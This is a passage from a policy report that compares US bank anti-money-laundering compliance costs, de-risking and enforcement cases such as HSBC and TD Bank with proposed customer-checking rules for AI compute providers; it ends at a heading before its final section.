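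The skeptics seem to have the better argument about paperwork. Examiners decide afterward whether a failure was "significant," so a cautious bank will still want a file showing that its failure was minor. Putting the standard into a regulation would help more than a director's speech did, because a bank could cite the regulation in a dispute.

Comments on FinCEN's proposal closed on June 9, 2026. As of early December, none of the agencies appears to have issued a final rule. FinCEN's proposal would give firms 12 months to comply after a final rule is issued, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* (2026). The new standard is therefore unlikely to apply before the end of 2027.

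### What eleven banks spent

The most careful public figures on cost come from GAO's 2020 audit. GAO chose 11 banks and credit unions of different sizes and types and calculated what each had spent on BSA duties in 2018. It counted software, outside contractors and staff time, including the time tellers and branch managers spent on compliance. It left out office space, depreciation on computer systems and fines.

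GAO reports that the totals ranged from about $14,000 at a small credit union to about $21 million at the largest bank. But the three smallest institutions spent a larger share of their operating expenses on the BSA (about 2 percent) than the three largest did (about 0.6 percent).

Compliance costs depended on the type of customer as well as the institution's size. Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks* reports that one large credit union spent 4.9 percent, far more than any other institution in the study. This was probably the credit union that served money services businesses and filed many of its 17,691 CTRs for them.

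Judgment turned out to be much more expensive than routine reporting:

| Task | Cost in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Filing a CTR | $3 to $12 |
| Checking a new customer | $5 to $44, and $15 on average |
| Producing a SAR, including the alerts that led nowhere | About $300 to $18,000 |

Most of the cost of a SAR came from looking for and investigating suspicious activity, and only about 7 percent came from completing and filing the report. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts to produce nine SARs. A SAR cost about 60 times as much as a CTR at one of the two largest banks and about 330 times as much at the other.

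These figures probably understate costs for the banking industry as a whole. GAO chose banks without recent formal enforcement actions over the BSA, so its sample excludes the high cost of fixing a program after such an action. It did not assess whether the banks' programs were effective. Ten of the 11 banks also saved money by avoiding certain products, customers or places, and the figures do not include what those customers lost. The sample is also too small to represent several thousand banks.

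Newer official figures are scarce. GAO's 2024 audit of CTRs measured the burden in reports rather than dollars, using FinCEN data to count about 167 million over ten years. At the 2018 average of $7 each, those reports would have cost about $1.2 billion, or about $120 million a year. In September 2025 FinCEN proposed a survey of compliance costs at casinos, money services businesses and other nonbank firms.

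### Why industry surveys give much larger totals

Egan and Heim cite LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a company that sells compliance data and software, for the cost of bank compliance. Its totals are much larger than GAO's figures would suggest. LexisNexis estimated that AML compliance cost American financial firms $25.3 billion in 2018, the year GAO studied.

American banks had operating expenses of roughly $460 billion that year. If they all spent between 0.6 and 2 percent of that on complying with the BSA, as the largest and smallest banks in GAO's study did, the total would be about $3 billion to $9 billion. Part of the gap exists because LexisNexis also covered insurers and investment firms and counted work such as sanctions checks.

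LexisNexis's survey method probably explains much of the rest. The company asks compliance managers what their firms spend and scales the answers up to the whole industry. Nobody checks the answers against the firms' accounts, and a manager may include staff whom the firm would employ anyway. A few very large firms can also change the total a lot. LexisNexis's worldwide figure fell from $274.1 billion in its 2022 survey to $206.1 billion in 2023, although nearly all the firms in the second survey said their costs had risen. The company also has a commercial reason to present compliance as expensive.

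Neither source gives a reliable national total. GAO's study is the better guide to the cost of particular tasks, which is more useful than a total for designing a compute rule.

### Fixed costs and small firms

Some compliance costs rise with the number of customers. Others stay about the same whether a firm has ten customers or a million, because every firm has to read the rule, write procedures, train staff and arrange an audit. A large firm spreads these fixed costs over more customers.

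Software has a similar effect. The smallest credit union in GAO's study searched its records by hand for every name on the lists that FinCEN sends to banks. Each list took about eight hours, and the searches made up 32 percent of its compliance costs. Most of the others had software that finished a list in an hour or less.

Small firms do have one advantage in that they can sometimes avoid building a system. When banks had to start identifying beneficial owners in 2018, a small credit union that opened one business account that year spent less than $100 to prepare. A very large bank spent about $3.7 million on new systems and training for some 4,000 people, but it opened more than 36,000 such accounts that year, so it also spent about $100 per account.

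### What Commerce expected its 2024 proposal to cost

In the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department estimated that its proposal for cloud companies would affect between 25 and 1,837 providers, each of which would check 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year. It expected each check to take about 20 minutes and cost $39. It also estimated that designing a customer identification program would take a manager 80 hours and cost $9,440.

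Commerce estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The high figure is more than 600 times the low one, mainly because Commerce did not know how many firms it was regulating. It reached its upper estimate of 1,837 firms by adding every telecommunications reseller in a census category to its core group of 25, though it conceded in the same Federal Register notice that most of those resellers would not resell cloud services.

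The Internet Infrastructure Coalition called these estimates unrealistic, and it was persuasive on two points. First, Commerce had probably counted far too few accounts. A provider must check every customer to find out which ones are foreign, and the Coalition thought the rule might extend to ordinary web hosting, with nearly 200 million live websites. Second, Commerce had included only a manager's time in the cost of designing a program. Most sign-up systems collect only what the provider needs for billing, so the provider would have to hire an identity-checking company and rebuild its sign-up process. One Coalition member estimated that this would take a smaller firm at least a year of engineering and cost more than $1 million.

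The Coalition's third objection was weaker. It compared the $39 check with a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, a software company. In that survey, one customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days, and nearly all the banks had at least 500 people working on KYC. These banks are a poor guide to the costs of a hosting company that checks a blogger's passport, and $39 is within the range that GAO found for opening bank accounts. But the survey may be a fair guide to the cost of checking a customer that wants 800 AI chips and has owners in four countries, for which Commerce had allowed the same 20 minutes as for every other customer.

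The dispute over setup costs matters most to small providers. The next table uses Commerce's lower estimates for the yearly costs of running a program and spreads the setup cost over ten years at Commerce's 7 percent discount rate. The last column replaces Commerce's $9,440 setup figure with the $1 million figure from the Coalition's member. Both columns leave out the extra costs of dealing with foreign resellers and reporting AI training.

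| New accounts a year | Cost per account, Commerce's setup cost | Cost per account, $1 million setup cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $850 | $14,000 |
| 100 | $120 | $1,440 |
| 1,000 | $47 | $180 |
| 100,000 | $39 | $40 |

The difference between the two estimates would hardly matter to a large cloud company. For a host with 100 new customers a year, many of whom may pay only a few dollars a month, either figure could exceed the profit on the account. Voci similarly argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that the costs would be prohibitive, especially for small businesses and new entrants. The Commerce Department thought that four large providers dominated the market. A rule that drove out small competitors would strengthen those providers further.

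### A high threshold

Commerce considered excluding small firms but decided against it because a hacker could use a small provider's servers to attack others. That reason is sensible in a rule against hacking, but it does not apply to large AI training runs, which a provider without enough suitable chips cannot host.

Voci asked for tiers that reflect a provider's size, complexity, products and risk, using the government's standard industry categories. Size could be misleading if Commerce measured it by number of employees, as definitions of a small business often do. A specialist firm that rents out AI chips may have 50 employees and 10,000 chips, while a web host with 500 employees may have no AI chips. A threshold based on each customer's computing separates the two more reliably.

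The next table compares a rule that covers every new customer, at $39 each, with one that covers only customers above a high threshold, at $4,500 each. The customer counts are invented, and the table leaves out fixed costs.

| Provider | New customers a year | Of these, above the threshold | Cost of checking everyone | Cost of checking those above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small web host | 5,000 | 0 | $195,000 | $0 |
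| AI-chip specialist | 200 | 10 | $7,800 | $45,000 |
| Large cloud company | 1,000,000 | 50 | $39 million | $225,000 |

The threshold moves most of the burden away from web hosts and large clouds and makes the specialist pay more than before. The specialist can afford it, because providers have to make these checks only on customers large enough to cover the cost. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a customer with 800 chips pays about $14 million a year, so a $4,500 check costs about 0.03 percent of the first year's revenue from that customer.

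A high threshold exempts many of the low-risk customers that a bank would need a risk-based program to identify, but a compute provider should still vary its effort among customers above the threshold. It can confirm a listed company's ownership from public accounts in an hour, and use the time saved to examine a new firm whose source of funds is unexplained.

### Sharing the work

Providers could also jointly pay for one service to check their customers. A company that rented from three providers would then submit its ownership papers only once. Commerce's proposal would let a provider adopt another's identification program, which would save the work of designing a program but not the work of checking customers.

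McKinsey, a consultancy that favors shared services, reports in *A KYC–AML utility* that banks have tried them many times and that most have failed. In Singapore, a group of banks found that their service would cost more than they expected it to save, partly because each bank had to move its old records and connect its own systems. Other projects ran into problems with privacy law or depended on a technology vendor whose interests differed from the banks'.

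Compute providers would have fewer old records to move, and their large customers are mostly companies, so privacy law would be less of an obstacle. But the savings would also be small. If 200 large customers each rented from two providers, a shared service would avoid 200 duplicate checks a year, saving $900,000 at $4,500 per check. That could pay for a few analysts, but not an elaborate system. The cheapest option would probably be to add a store of verified ownership documents to a clearinghouse that already adds up customers' computing.

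### A safe harbor

The Coalition also asked for safe harbors, which would protect a firm from punishment if it took specified steps and a bad customer still got through. This would address the fear of being judged in hindsight that makes banks document everything. Small providers would benefit most, because they cannot afford lawyers to work out how much checking is enough.

However, a safe harbor turns a risk-based program back into a checklist. A provider that has completed the listed steps gains nothing by asking further questions about a customer that still looks odd. The list should therefore cover matters with a definite answer, such as whether the provider has traced every owner and counted the chips correctly. The safe harbor should not protect a provider that knew a customer was lying or deliberately avoided finding out.

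Providers with no customer near the threshold could have very little to do. A web host, for example, could meet its entire duty by keeping an accurate inventory of its chips and confirming once a year that it has too few to put any customer over the threshold.

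## Preventing the loss of service to whole regions and trades

A bank can avoid the cost of checking a risky customer by refusing to serve it. According to *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, the Treasury defines de-risking as banks indiscriminately ending or restricting business with broad categories of customers instead of judging each one. The Treasury considers this contrary to the risk-based approach, but a bank concerned only with profit can easily end up doing it.

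### Why a bank drops a lawful client

A bank has a financial reason to keep a client only if:

yearly profit before AML costs > cost of checks + (chance of a fine × size of the fine)

Suppose a small money transmitter sends immigrants' wages to their families in Somalia. It breaks no law, but its bank can't be sure of that. The next table uses invented numbers and a fine of $40 million.

| Client | Yearly profit | Cost of checks | Chance of a fine × $40 million | What the bank gains or loses |
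|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transmitter | $30,000 | $20,000 | 1 in 2,000: $20,000 | Loses $10,000 |
| The same firm, checked more closely | $30,000 | $25,000 | 1 in 4,000: $10,000 | Loses $5,000 |
| Large transmitter | $300,000 | $60,000 | 1 in 400: $100,000 | Gains $140,000 |

The bank drops the small transmitter and keeps the large one, although the large one is five times as likely to cause a fine. The bank won't keep the small firm under closer checks, because the firm earns it too little to pay for them. The bank's calculation leaves out the harm to families in Somalia. Estimating each client's risk also costs money, so a bank may apply one estimate to a whole trade or country and drop everyone in it.

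### How far banks withdrew

The World Bank's *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015) surveyed 110 banking authorities, 20 large international banks and 170 smaller banks about the years from 2012 to mid-2015. About half of the authorities, a slightly larger share of the smaller banks and 75 percent of the large banks reported a decline in correspondent relationships. The Caribbean seemed worst affected. Authorities most often named money transmitters as the affected clients. The survey shows how widespread the decline was but not how many relationships ended, and only 39 percent of the smaller banks replied.

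Payment records give a better measure. The Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondents worldwide fell by 22 percent between 2011 and 2019. The Financial Stability Board, a group of financial regulators and central banks, found that from 2011 to 2017 the number fell by 9.3 percent in Northern America and 27.6 percent in the rest of the Americas. In Oceania, the number of active correspondents for dollar payments fell by 27 percent.

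Some places have very few correspondent banking links to lose, which these averages don't show. The International Monetary Fund reported in 2016 that only two of Belize's nine banks still had full correspondent services. Several Pacific island states depend on one or two foreign banks, so a single bank's decision to leave can threaten a country's ability to pay for imports.

Somalia had almost no working banks, and Somalis abroad sent money home through transmitters that needed bank accounts in the countries where they collected it. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the account of Dahabshiil, the largest of these transmitters. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which by then handled most transfers from the United States to Somalia, closed its transmitters' accounts. Just Security's *Treasury is taking a more proactive approach to bank de-risking* notes that nearly all banks had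 made the same decision about Somali-American transmitters. Each bank may have had a sensible reason for this, but together they cut off a lawful trade.

### How much of the decline AML rules caused

No study appears to give a reliable percentage for how much of the loss of service AML rules caused. In the World Bank survey, smaller banks mostly blamed economics, while large banks and authorities blamed both economics and AML concerns. Large banks also said that uncertainty about checking their customers' customers made them cautious. According to graces.community's repost of the official fact sheet, *Treasury Department announces 2023 de-risking strategy*, the Treasury's 2023 review called profitability the primary factor but said that the cost of AML compliance affects it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* criticizes the review on this point.

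The question may not have a single answer. In the example above, the bank would keep the small transmitter if its profit rose by more than $10,000 or if its AML costs fell by more than $10,000. Low profit and AML costs each explain the whole decision, so it makes little sense to add up their separate shares. Still, AML concerns seem to have affected which countries lost the most. Central Banking's *BIS research finds 20% drop in active correspondent banks* reports on a study by Rice, von Peter and Boar, which found that almost all countries had lost correspondent banks, with larger losses in countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit finance.

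### Where the money went

Most of the affected banks in the World Bank survey found another correspondent, though some paid much more. The World Bank could not tell how many had moved to nested accounts. Payments through Swift, the main network for bank messages, kept growing while correspondent relationships disappeared. But the ABA Banking Journal points out that the number of messages could also rise because each payment now passes through more banks.

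The clearest evidence on money transmitters comes from a 2018 GAO study of remittances to Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia. All 12 transmitters that GAO interviewed had lost bank accounts or faced new restrictions, and nine had turned to channels outside the banking system, such as cash couriers. Some carried cash across borders to reach Somalia. GAO found that the Treasury had no data on how much money had moved this way. Twelve firms are a small sample, but their experience supports the World Bank's warning that turning customers away could push payments into unregulated channels and make them harder to trace.

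Lawful trade suffered too. Borchert, De Haas and colleagues found that companies in emerging Europe exported less after their banks lost correspondents. Higher sales at home made up for only part of the lost exports, and the companies' revenue and employment fell.

### Charities and the American dispute over debanking

According to Thomson Reuters, embassies, money services businesses and charities were the first groups that American banks judged too risky or too expensive to serve after 2001. In a 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, an association of nonprofits, two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported trouble with banks, most often delayed transfers. 42 percent carried cash when they could not send money through a bank.

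In American politics, the argument has mostly been about other trades. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that processed payments for merchants suspected of fraud, especially payday lenders. The FDIC had earlier published a list of merchant types it associated with high risk, including payday lenders and sellers of guns and ammunition. Critics said banks took the list as a hint to drop lawful businesses. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department ended the operation in 2017. A similar dispute followed in 2022 and 2023, when the FDIC wrote to about two dozen banks asking them to pause or not expand cryptocurrency services.

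On August 7, 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to stop using "reputation risk" in bank supervision and to look for banks that had refused customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. That October, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed to bar their examiners from pressing banks to close accounts on such grounds. In December the Comptroller's office reported that between 2020 and 2023 the nine largest national banks had restricted service to some lawful industries, including oil and gas, firearms and tobacco, or required extra approval to serve them.

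The Comptroller's findings support the complaint about industries better than the complaint about individuals' politics. Reuters reviewed 8,361 complaints to the federal consumer bureau about closed accounts and found only 35 that mentioned terms such as politics or religion. However, customers may not know why they lost an account, because a bank cannot disclose that it filed a suspicious activity report. The order also does little for the Somali transmitter, because a bank can drop it for fear of an AML fine without any political motive.

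### What governments have tried

In August 2014 Congress let the Treasury rely on state regulators' examinations of money transmitters, partly to reassure banks. Merchants Bank closed its transmitters' accounts six months later. The World Bank recommended that correspondent banks give at least three months' notice, explain their reasons and consider limits or trial periods before ending a relationship. It also asked supervisors to say clearly that they would not apply zero tolerance to banks that failed to detect laundering.

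The Treasury's 2023 strategy, which Congress ordered, repeated much of this advice. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2023), it recommended notice periods where possible, risk-based supervision, and counting changes in banks' relationships with foreign banks, money transmitters and charities. Thomson Reuters reported that experts were quick to doubt the strategy would change anything. There still appear to be no public figures showing that fewer lawful clients lose their accounts. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal to reserve serious enforcement for significant failures would go further, because it would lower the fine a bank expects when it decides whether to keep a client.

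In Britain, a payment firm must generally give a customer 90 days' notice before closing an account and explain why, with exceptions for suspected crime. The rule applies to contracts made since April 28, 2026. It gives the customer time to correct a mistake or find another bank, but does not make the customer profitable to serve.

In 2024 Australia agreed to guarantee up to A$2 billion of the bank ANZ's Pacific business, and ANZ promised to stay in nine Pacific countries for ten years. Just Security argues that the United States likewise needs ways to share risk with banks when nearly all of them refuse the same customers. A guarantee seems to be the most reliable remedy, since it makes staying less risky for the bank and comes with a promise to stay, though taxpayers bear part of the risk.

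### Who might lose access to computing power

A compute provider makes a similar calculation, but the cost of checks hardly matters when a large customer pays millions of dollars a year. The danger is a penalty that outweighs the profit, such as losing access to new chips. The next table again uses a price of $2 per chip-hour. It assumes that profit is 20 percent of revenue and that a serious violation would cost the provider $500 million.

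| Customer | Yearly profit | Chance of a serious violation | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with 800 chips and unexplained investors | $2.8 million | 1 percent | $5 million | Refuse |
| The same startup after the provider traces its owners | $2.8 million | 0.1 percent | $0.5 million | Accept |
| University with 50 chips, if its use counts toward a shared limit | $175,000 | 0.1 percent | $0.5 million | Refuse |
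| The same university, if only its own use counts | $175,000 | None | None | Accept |

Good checks can therefore keep large customers from being excluded, though they could not do this for the small transmitter. Whether small customers are excluded depends more on how the government writes the threshold. If the November 2026 remote-access rule turns out to limit an operator's Chinese customers as a group, every chip rented to a small Chinese startup will use up part of an allowance that the operator could sell to a bigger client.

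The rule itself causes some exclusion. Besides Chinese companies, it covers those based in Lebanon, Iraq and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, countries that are also under a US arms embargo, although Commerce's concern is plainly China. It is unclear whether a public university counts as a "company". A provider goes beyond the rule if it refuses a Singaporean startup because a Chinese fund owns 10 percent of it, or refuses a Lebanese university that wants 20 chips.

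Technology firms have made both kinds of choice before. In 2018 the messaging company Slack closed the accounts of people who had connected from Iran, including some who lived in Canada and the United States, and later apologized for its mistakes. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic barred any business more than 50 percent owned by companies from unsupported countries such as China, wherever the business operated. That policy is broad, but a startup with a small Chinese investor can tell from it that it still qualifies.

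### Conduct since the November 2026 rule

The first large effect was on chip deliveries. Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The state ordered most of this halt, because such shipments now need a license. But Morrison Foerster notes that the rule excludes buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, subject to reporting. If Nvidia's halt includes those buyers, it goes further than the rule requires.

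Lenders also reacted. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, relays a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, though nobody had reported a canceled deal. According to a Chinese market report, 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), one bank abandoned a $372 million loan to the operator Digital Halo and a fund left a $300 million loan for a Thai data center.

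Some of this caution is prudent. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes lenders asking Zankore, an Indonesian cloud company, whether it can lawfully import and use the chips that their loan of up to $3.1 billion would buy. Zankore needs to know this anyway. Declining every deal with a Chinese customer is closer to de-risking. The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’* (2026) reports that several bankers had decided not to take part in such deals or had put them on hold. Olaf Groth, a professor it quotes, expects a possible "ripple effect" on other customers who share the same data centers.

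Data-center operators with Chinese tenants are also trying to sell their Nvidia chips, according to reports cited in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). The paper notes that Chinese companies may still lawfully build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, so some of the demand could move there.

The evidence doesn't yet show a general retreat. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), a property consultant in Johor says that capital has become "more selective" but has not fled. AsiaOne reports that Asia-Pacific borrowers raised $36.9 billion for data centers in 2026 up to December 2, 45 percent more than in 2025. Most of that came before the rule. No public report from the rule's first weeks appears to describe a cloud provider dropping universities or startups as a class, though these are also the customers least likely to make the news.

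### Reducing exclusion that no one ordered

Commerce could start by telling providers which customers are safe to serve. It should count each customer's use separately and state that a customer well below the threshold cannot put the provider in breach, unless the provider knows the customer is working with others to exceed the threshold. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, thinks the current threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center, so an operator can't rely on being small to avoid the rule.

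Customers with Chinese investors need a similar assurance. Commerce could state that a small minority stake, such as 10 percent without a board seat or veto, does not by itself count against a customer. In harder cases, the customer itself should be able to ask for a binding decision and show it to every provider. At present each provider has to decide for itself, and the cautious ones will refuse these customers.

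A provider with doubts about an existing customer should first consider a smaller allocation of chips or closer monitoring, much as the World Bank suggested for correspondent banks. If it still wants to end service, it should give reasons and 90 days' notice, unless it has evidence of deception or the law requires it to stop at once. The customer could use that time to respond to the provider's reasons, or to finish a training run and move its data.

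Providers should also report how many customers above a modest size they refuse or drop, by country and by reason, and Commerce should publish the totals. Bank regulators had no such figures when correspondent banks began to withdraw, so they had to rely on surveys. If the totals showed that nearly every provider was refusing universities in a particular country, clearer rules might not be enough. The government could then offer vetted users time on public computers, or share the risk with one provider that agreed to serve them.

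## Supervising and punishing failures

Banks drop customers partly because they fear penalties, but heavy penalties are rare and tend to come late. HSBC and TD Bank paid two of the largest such penalties in American history, years after supervisors had told them about their weaknesses.

### How an examination becomes a case

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and state regulators cover most of the others. FinCEN leaves most routine examinations to these agencies. Examiners review most banks every 12 to 18 months, and the OCC keeps permanent teams at the largest. Examiners read a bank's own audits, sample its accounts and alerts, and check whether the staff made sensible decisions.

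When examiners find a weakness, they usually begin by telling the bank's board in private to fix it. If the bank doesn't, the supervisor can issue a public order. FinCEN can add a civil penalty, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. Each of the main tools has a weakness:

| Tool | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Takes money from the bank | Shareholders pay, and the managers responsible may have left |
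| Deferred prosecution | Prosecutors file charges but drop them if the bank keeps its promises for a set period | Prosecutors may hesitate to revive the charges |
| Outside monitor | A specialist checks the bank's repairs and reports to the government | The monitor cannot punish anyone |
| Growth limit | Stops the bank from expanding until it has fixed the problem | Borrowers who did nothing wrong may find it harder to get a loan |
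| Charges or bans against individuals | Punishes the people responsible | It is hard to prove what a senior manager knew |
| Loss of license | Closes the bank | The damage to depositors makes the threat hard to believe for a large bank |

### HSBC and the Mexican cash

From 2003 to 2006, HSBC's American bank operated under an agreement with its regulators to improve its customer files and its monitoring of payments. A year after the agreement ended, the bank had fewer AML employees than its own plans required, and executives froze staffing to raise profits. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012), which HSBC agreed to as part of its settlement, describes the results.

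The bank sorted countries into four risk categories and generally left customers in the two lowest out of its automatic monitoring. It put Mexico in the lowest category despite repeated public warnings about drug money there, so it failed to screen more than $670 billion in transfers from its sister bank, HSBC Mexico, between 2006 and 2009. It also bought over $9.4 billion in dollar bills from HSBC Mexico after ending monthly checks on such purchases. In early 2008, four employees reviewed 13,000 to 15,000 alerts a month about suspicious transfers, which left them about three minutes for each.

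Drug traffickers deposited hundreds of thousands of dollars a day at HSBC Mexico, in boxes made to fit the tellers' windows. In February 2008, HSBC Mexico's chief executive learned that Mexican police had a recording of a drug lord who called the bank the place to launder money. The warning reached the head of the HSBC group, but nobody passed it on to HSBC's American bank. HSBC Mexico sent a record $4.1 billion in cash to the United States that year. In total, at least $881 million in drug money went through the American bank.

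The examiners had noticed many of the problems. A 2012 Senate investigation found that the OCC had raised 83 AML concerns with HSBC's American bank over about five years without taking formal action. The OCC finally issued a public order in October 2010.

In December 2012, HSBC agreed to forfeit $1.256 billion and pay $665 million in civil penalties, according to the US Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*. The settlement also covered about $660 million in payments that broke US sanctions on countries such as Iran and Cuba. HSBC earned about $20.6 billion before tax that year, so the penalties cost it roughly five weeks' profit. HSBC replaced almost all of its senior managers and took back bonuses from its top compliance officers.

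Prosecutors deferred the charges against HSBC for five years instead of seeking a conviction, which could have cost its American bank its license. Lower-ranking prosecutors had opposed the decision and listed as many as 175 possible charges, according to *HSBC moved vast sums of dirty money after paying record laundering fine*, an investigation by the journalists' consortium ICIJ. Nobody went to prison. House committee staff concluded in 2016 that Justice Department leaders had overruled a recommendation to prosecute because they feared damage to the financial system.

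### Five years under a monitor

The settlement required HSBC to accept an outside monitor, the former New York prosecutor Michael Cherkasky. He first reported that HSBC's leaders seemed committed but that many repairs "did not begin in earnest until early 2013", after the settlement, according to The Independent's *HSBC told to beef up anti-money laundering programme*. HSBC disputed this. In 2015 he found progress but called it too slow, and he criticized managers in the American business for not accepting the role of internal auditors, according to International Business Times' *HSBC 'Too Slow' To Reform After Money Laundering Allegations*. A year later he still found weak technology and missing customer information, according to Malay Mail (2016).

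The public saw only summaries of this work. A judge ordered the release of one of the monitor's reports, but an appeals court decided that it could stay secret, as Shearman & Sterling's *Second Circuit Finds That HSBC Monitor’s Reports Need Not Be Publicly Disclosed* explains. The agreement expired in December 2017. HSBC said in *Expiration of 2012 Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2017) that it had kept all its commitments and that the Justice Department would ask the court to dismiss the charges.

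Leaked SARs later gave a less favorable picture of HSBC. ICIJ found that between 2013 and 2017, the bank's American staff had reported 16 shell companies but could not supply basic facts about them, such as who owned them. The companies had moved nearly $1.5 billion through HSBC in Hong Kong. The bank also filed three reports on WCM, a Ponzi scheme, while continuing to serve it. In the week after an American court ordered WCM's accounts frozen, the scheme withdrew more than $7 million from HSBC.

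ICIJ and its partners saw only 73 of HSBC's suspicious activity reports, and the bank files tens of thousands each year. A report is also not proof of a crime, so we can't tell from the leak how common such cases were. But the WCM case is good evidence that a bank can meet its duty to report a customer without doing much to stop the customer.

### TD Bank's unmonitored payments

TD Bank, the American arm of a large Canadian group, got into trouble mainly because it refused to spend more. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), senior executives held its budget flat for years while its profits and risks grew. The bank added no new monitoring rules between 2014 and late 2022, although its regulators and its own auditors repeatedly raised concerns. It deliberately left most checks and all domestic automated transfers out of its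 automatic monitoring. From January 2018 to April 2024, it failed to monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion.

Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank. The largest gave employees over $57,000 in gift cards to keep processing its huge cash deposits. Another withdrew money from cash machines in Colombia, using cards that five TD employees had helped it obtain.

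In October 2024, TD became the first American bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering. It agreed to pay about $1.89 billion in the criminal case, after a 20 percent reduction for cooperation. It did not get the full reduction because it was slow to tell prosecutors about relevant problems. Regulators' penalties brought the total to $3.09 billion, according to Banking Dive. TD also had to accept outside monitors, for three years under its plea and four years under its settlement with FinCEN.

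The OCC also limited the growth of TD's two American banks (OCC, 2024). They may not hold more assets than they did on September 30, 2024, about $434 billion. If they miss the deadlines for repairs, the OCC can make them cut their assets by up to 7 percent, and again in each following year. They need the OCC's approval to open branches, and their boards must justify spending on the repairs before paying dividends.

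TD responded by selling assets. American Banker's *TD Bank has shrunk U.S. assets by $48B since asset cap* reports that the bank had cut its American assets by $48 billion, mostly giving up less profitable business to make room for credit cards and other loans. By May 2026 its American results were strong, although the cap was still in force. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026) reports that TD spent $561 million on AML repairs in 2026 and expects to spend $350 million to $400 million in 2027, when it plans to finish the work assigned to its managers. Regulators will still need to see that the repairs last.

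In July 2026 a court sentenced a former assistant store manager to 46 months in prison for helping launderers. The IRS's *Two TD bank insiders sentenced to prison for facilitating money laundering, fraud* (2026) also reports a 24-month sentence for another former employee, for fraud and false bank records. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged any of the senior executives who kept the budget flat.

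### Two penalties in 2026

On August 3, 2026, FinCEN announced a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services, its largest ever against a securities broker. The firm had already paid $14.5 million in a 2018 settlement. Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* (2026) explains that the new penalty is based largely on the firm's failure to make improvements after that settlement. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, found that the firm had again failed to properly monitor foreign-currency transfers, including more than 60,000 transactions worth $10 billion.

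New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) fined the Swedish bank Swedbank $50 million in July 2026 for withholding information about its dealings with Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm whose files leaked in 2016. Morrison Foerster notes that the fine was for the bank's lack of candor with its regulator, not for its AML failures. Swedbank's *Settlement with DFS* (2026) says the bank failed to disclose the information in 2016 and 2018, so the penalty came roughly eight to ten years after the conduct.

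### Whether penalties changed conduct

Critics of these settlements say that large banks treat fines as a cost of business. HSBC and UBS broke promises they had made in earlier settlements. ICIJ's *Global banks defy U.S. crackdowns by serving oligarchs, criminals and terrorists* reports that five large banks kept profiting from risky customers after U.S. authorities fined them. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (Lund and Sarin, 2021) found that, among public companies in many industries, repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders but paid smaller fines relative to their size.

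When fines are small, shareholders may not add much to the punishment. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied British penalties and found that share-price losses averaged nearly nine times the fine. But firms suffered this loss of reputation only when they had harmed their own customers or investors, and the share prices of those that had harmed outsiders did not fall and may have risen slightly. Laundering mostly harms outsiders, as would a dangerous AI model trained on rented chips.

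TD's shares fell more than 5 percent on the day of its settlement. The bank had already set aside about $3 billion for fines, so investors were probably reacting mainly to the growth limit. This is only one case, but it suggests that a limit on future business can worry shareholders more than a fine they expect.

The strongest evidence that enforcement changed banks' conduct is in staffing and spending. HSBC increased the number of people reviewing transfer alerts from four to about 430, and its compliance staff from a few hundred to several thousand. TD is paying for technology upgrades it had put off for years. The study of Italian bank inspections found that reporting can improve too. There is less evidence that penalties made banks give up profitable customers, and a former HSBC manager told BuzzFeed News that the message from above was "Make it look like we're doing more."

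Enforcement can also hurt people outside the bank. *The Real Effects of Banking Supervision* (Danisewicz, McGowan and colleagues, 2018) linked formal orders against American banks to reduced lending and temporary damage to local economies. The study covered many kinds of orders, so it does not isolate the effect of AML cases.

### What Commerce can do now

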